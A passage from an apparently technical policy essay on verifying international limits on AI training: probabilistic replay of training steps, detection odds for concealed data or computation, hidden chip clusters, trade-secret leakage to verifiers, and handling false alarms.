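As an example of what those later checks could achieve, suppose a model with 400 billion weights trains on 15 trillion tokens in a million steps, or 15 million tokens per step. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, the run takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 10,000 H100 chips would finish it in about 104 days, or nine seconds per step.

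Suppose the verifier replays each step with a probability of 0.1 percent, or about 1,000 steps in all. A trusted cluster of 100 similar chips could replay them in a little over ten days. The developer can't save the state before every step, because the weights and two running averages take up 4.8 terabytes, and a million copies would fill 4.8 exabytes. But if the developer publishes a digest after each step, and a beacon value then determines whether the verifier will replay that step, it has to keep only the 1,000 or so selected states, which take up about 5 petabytes.

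If every replay matches to the last bit when the developer is honest, the spot-check formula gives these results:

| What the developer conceals | False steps in the record | Chance that replay finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Banned data in 1 percent of the run (150 billion tokens) | 10,000 | over 99.9% |
| Banned data in 0.3 percent (45 billion tokens) | 3,000 | 95% |
| Reinforcement learning on a forbidden task for 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 63% |
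| 1.5 billion tokens of banned data | 100 | 10% |
| One undeclared batch (15 million tokens) | 1 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 extra steps, recorded as a single step | 1 | 0.1% |
| A separate run on undeclared chips | 0 | 0% |

The extra steps in the second-to-last row would add a tenth to the run's computation but produce only one false link in the record, so random replay is a poor way to enforce a limit on computation. Checking how far the weights move and when the digests are published works better. The weights would move much further across the false link than across its neighbours, and the same chips would need more than ten days to do the hidden work, which would leave a gap in the published digests. If every batch needs a fresh beacon value, the developer can't train ahead to fill the gap.

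Raising the replay rate to 1 percent would catch the 100-step fraud 63 percent of the time, but the trusted cluster would need ten times as many chips or more than three months.

### Chips outside the scheme

The last row of the table gives the most serious objection to all of these designs. Even if Plan A met its target exactly, up to 1.5 percent of a country's chips could be hidden elsewhere. A country with the equivalent of ten million H100s could hide the equivalent of 150,000. Shavit estimated that training a trillion-weight model would take 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations, or about 1.5 million H100-days at peak speed. The hidden chips could do that in ten days at peak speed, or in 25 days at 40 percent of peak.

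The low-trust draft treats hidden data centres as out of scope and calls the solutions more political than technical. Other proposals suggest ways to find them. Shavit proposes tracking chips from the factory to their owners, which is feasible because fewer than two dozen plants could make suitable chips in 2023. Baker and colleagues add satellite images, information from suppliers, financial audits and whistleblowers. None of these methods can rule out a modest hidden cluster, particularly one built from chips sold before tracking began.

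The objection is weaker against an agreement that aims to slow a race. A state confined to 1.5 percent of its chips trains with about one sixty-seventh of the computation it could otherwise use. If monitored chips accept only approved models, the state also has to use the hidden cluster to run the resulting model for its users. Reinforcement learning complicates this, because most of its computation may go into generating answers, as it did in INTELLECT-2. The state could disguise some of that work as ordinary inference on monitored chips, but it would have to use a fixed model there, whose answers would become less useful as the hidden model changed.

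### Trade secrets

Under an international agreement, the verifier who wants to check a developer's data, weights and settings may be a hostile government. Shavit, like Choi and colleagues, therefore suggests that the developer first hand over only hashes and later open the files inside a trusted cluster. In Shavit's version, the cluster has no outside connections. The evaluation environment in the low-trust draft works in much the same way but uses devices that only one side trusts.

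Both designs still have to prevent leaks through timing, radio signals or power lines. At 1,000 bits a second, leaking a terabyte of weights would take about 250 years, but leaking a page of text that describes a better way to train would take less than a minute. Limits on the volume of outgoing data therefore protect weights much better than they protect ideas. Hyperparameters are among the easiest secrets to steal because a complete list of them fits on a few pages.

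A malicious verifier could also use false alarms to extract information. If it can trigger a fault whenever some fact about the developer's data is true, each fault reveals one bit. The draft suggests agreeing in advance on how many faults can occur before they become grounds for suspicion.

### Failed matches and false alarms

A failed match can come from a hardware fault or a mistake in the checking software as well as from fraud. According to the low-trust draft, a cheater can escape blame if the parties are able to dismiss mismatches as malfunctions, but the agreement will soon collapse if they treat every mismatch as a violation. The draft cites the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons as a warning about acting on ambiguous technical evidence.

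In a million-step run, suppose one honest step in 10,000 fails its replay. With 1,000 replays per run, about one honest run in ten will produce at least one false alarm, so auditing 20 honest runs a year would produce about two false alarms. If the verifier excuses one failure per run, it will rarely accuse an honest developer, but its chance of catching a run with 1,000 false steps drops from 63 to 26 percent. For a run with 3,000 false steps, the chance drops from 95 to 80 percent.

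A better response to a failure would be for the verifier to replay more steps. The developer could save the states for a random 1 percent of steps, which would take up 48 petabytes, and the verifier would normally replay a tenth of those steps. After a mismatch, it would replay the other 9,000. An honest run should then produce about one more failure, while a run with 1,000 false steps should produce about nine. This wouldn't detect a fraud of only a few steps, which would look the same as a hardware fault.

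For those cases, the draft proposes that the parties agree beforehand on a procedure in which the developer discloses more at each stage until the investigators can tell whether the mismatch came from error or malice. It doesn't specify the procedure and treats the meaning of "investigation" as partly a political question. Both sides would also have to test the system together before the agreement takes effect, so that they know which faults the hardware produces when no one is cheating, and how often.

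Committing to seeds and settings would make these investigations easier, because investigators could repeat the disputed step and see exactly which numbers differ. An isolated wrong value in one chip's output suggests a fault, whereas changes across the whole gradient suggest different data or a different learning rate. But a single flipped bit can also affect a whole step, and a state that expected an investigation might try to disguise fraud as a hardware fault. Investigators would therefore need records from the chips involved, including records of earlier faults, as well as the replay.
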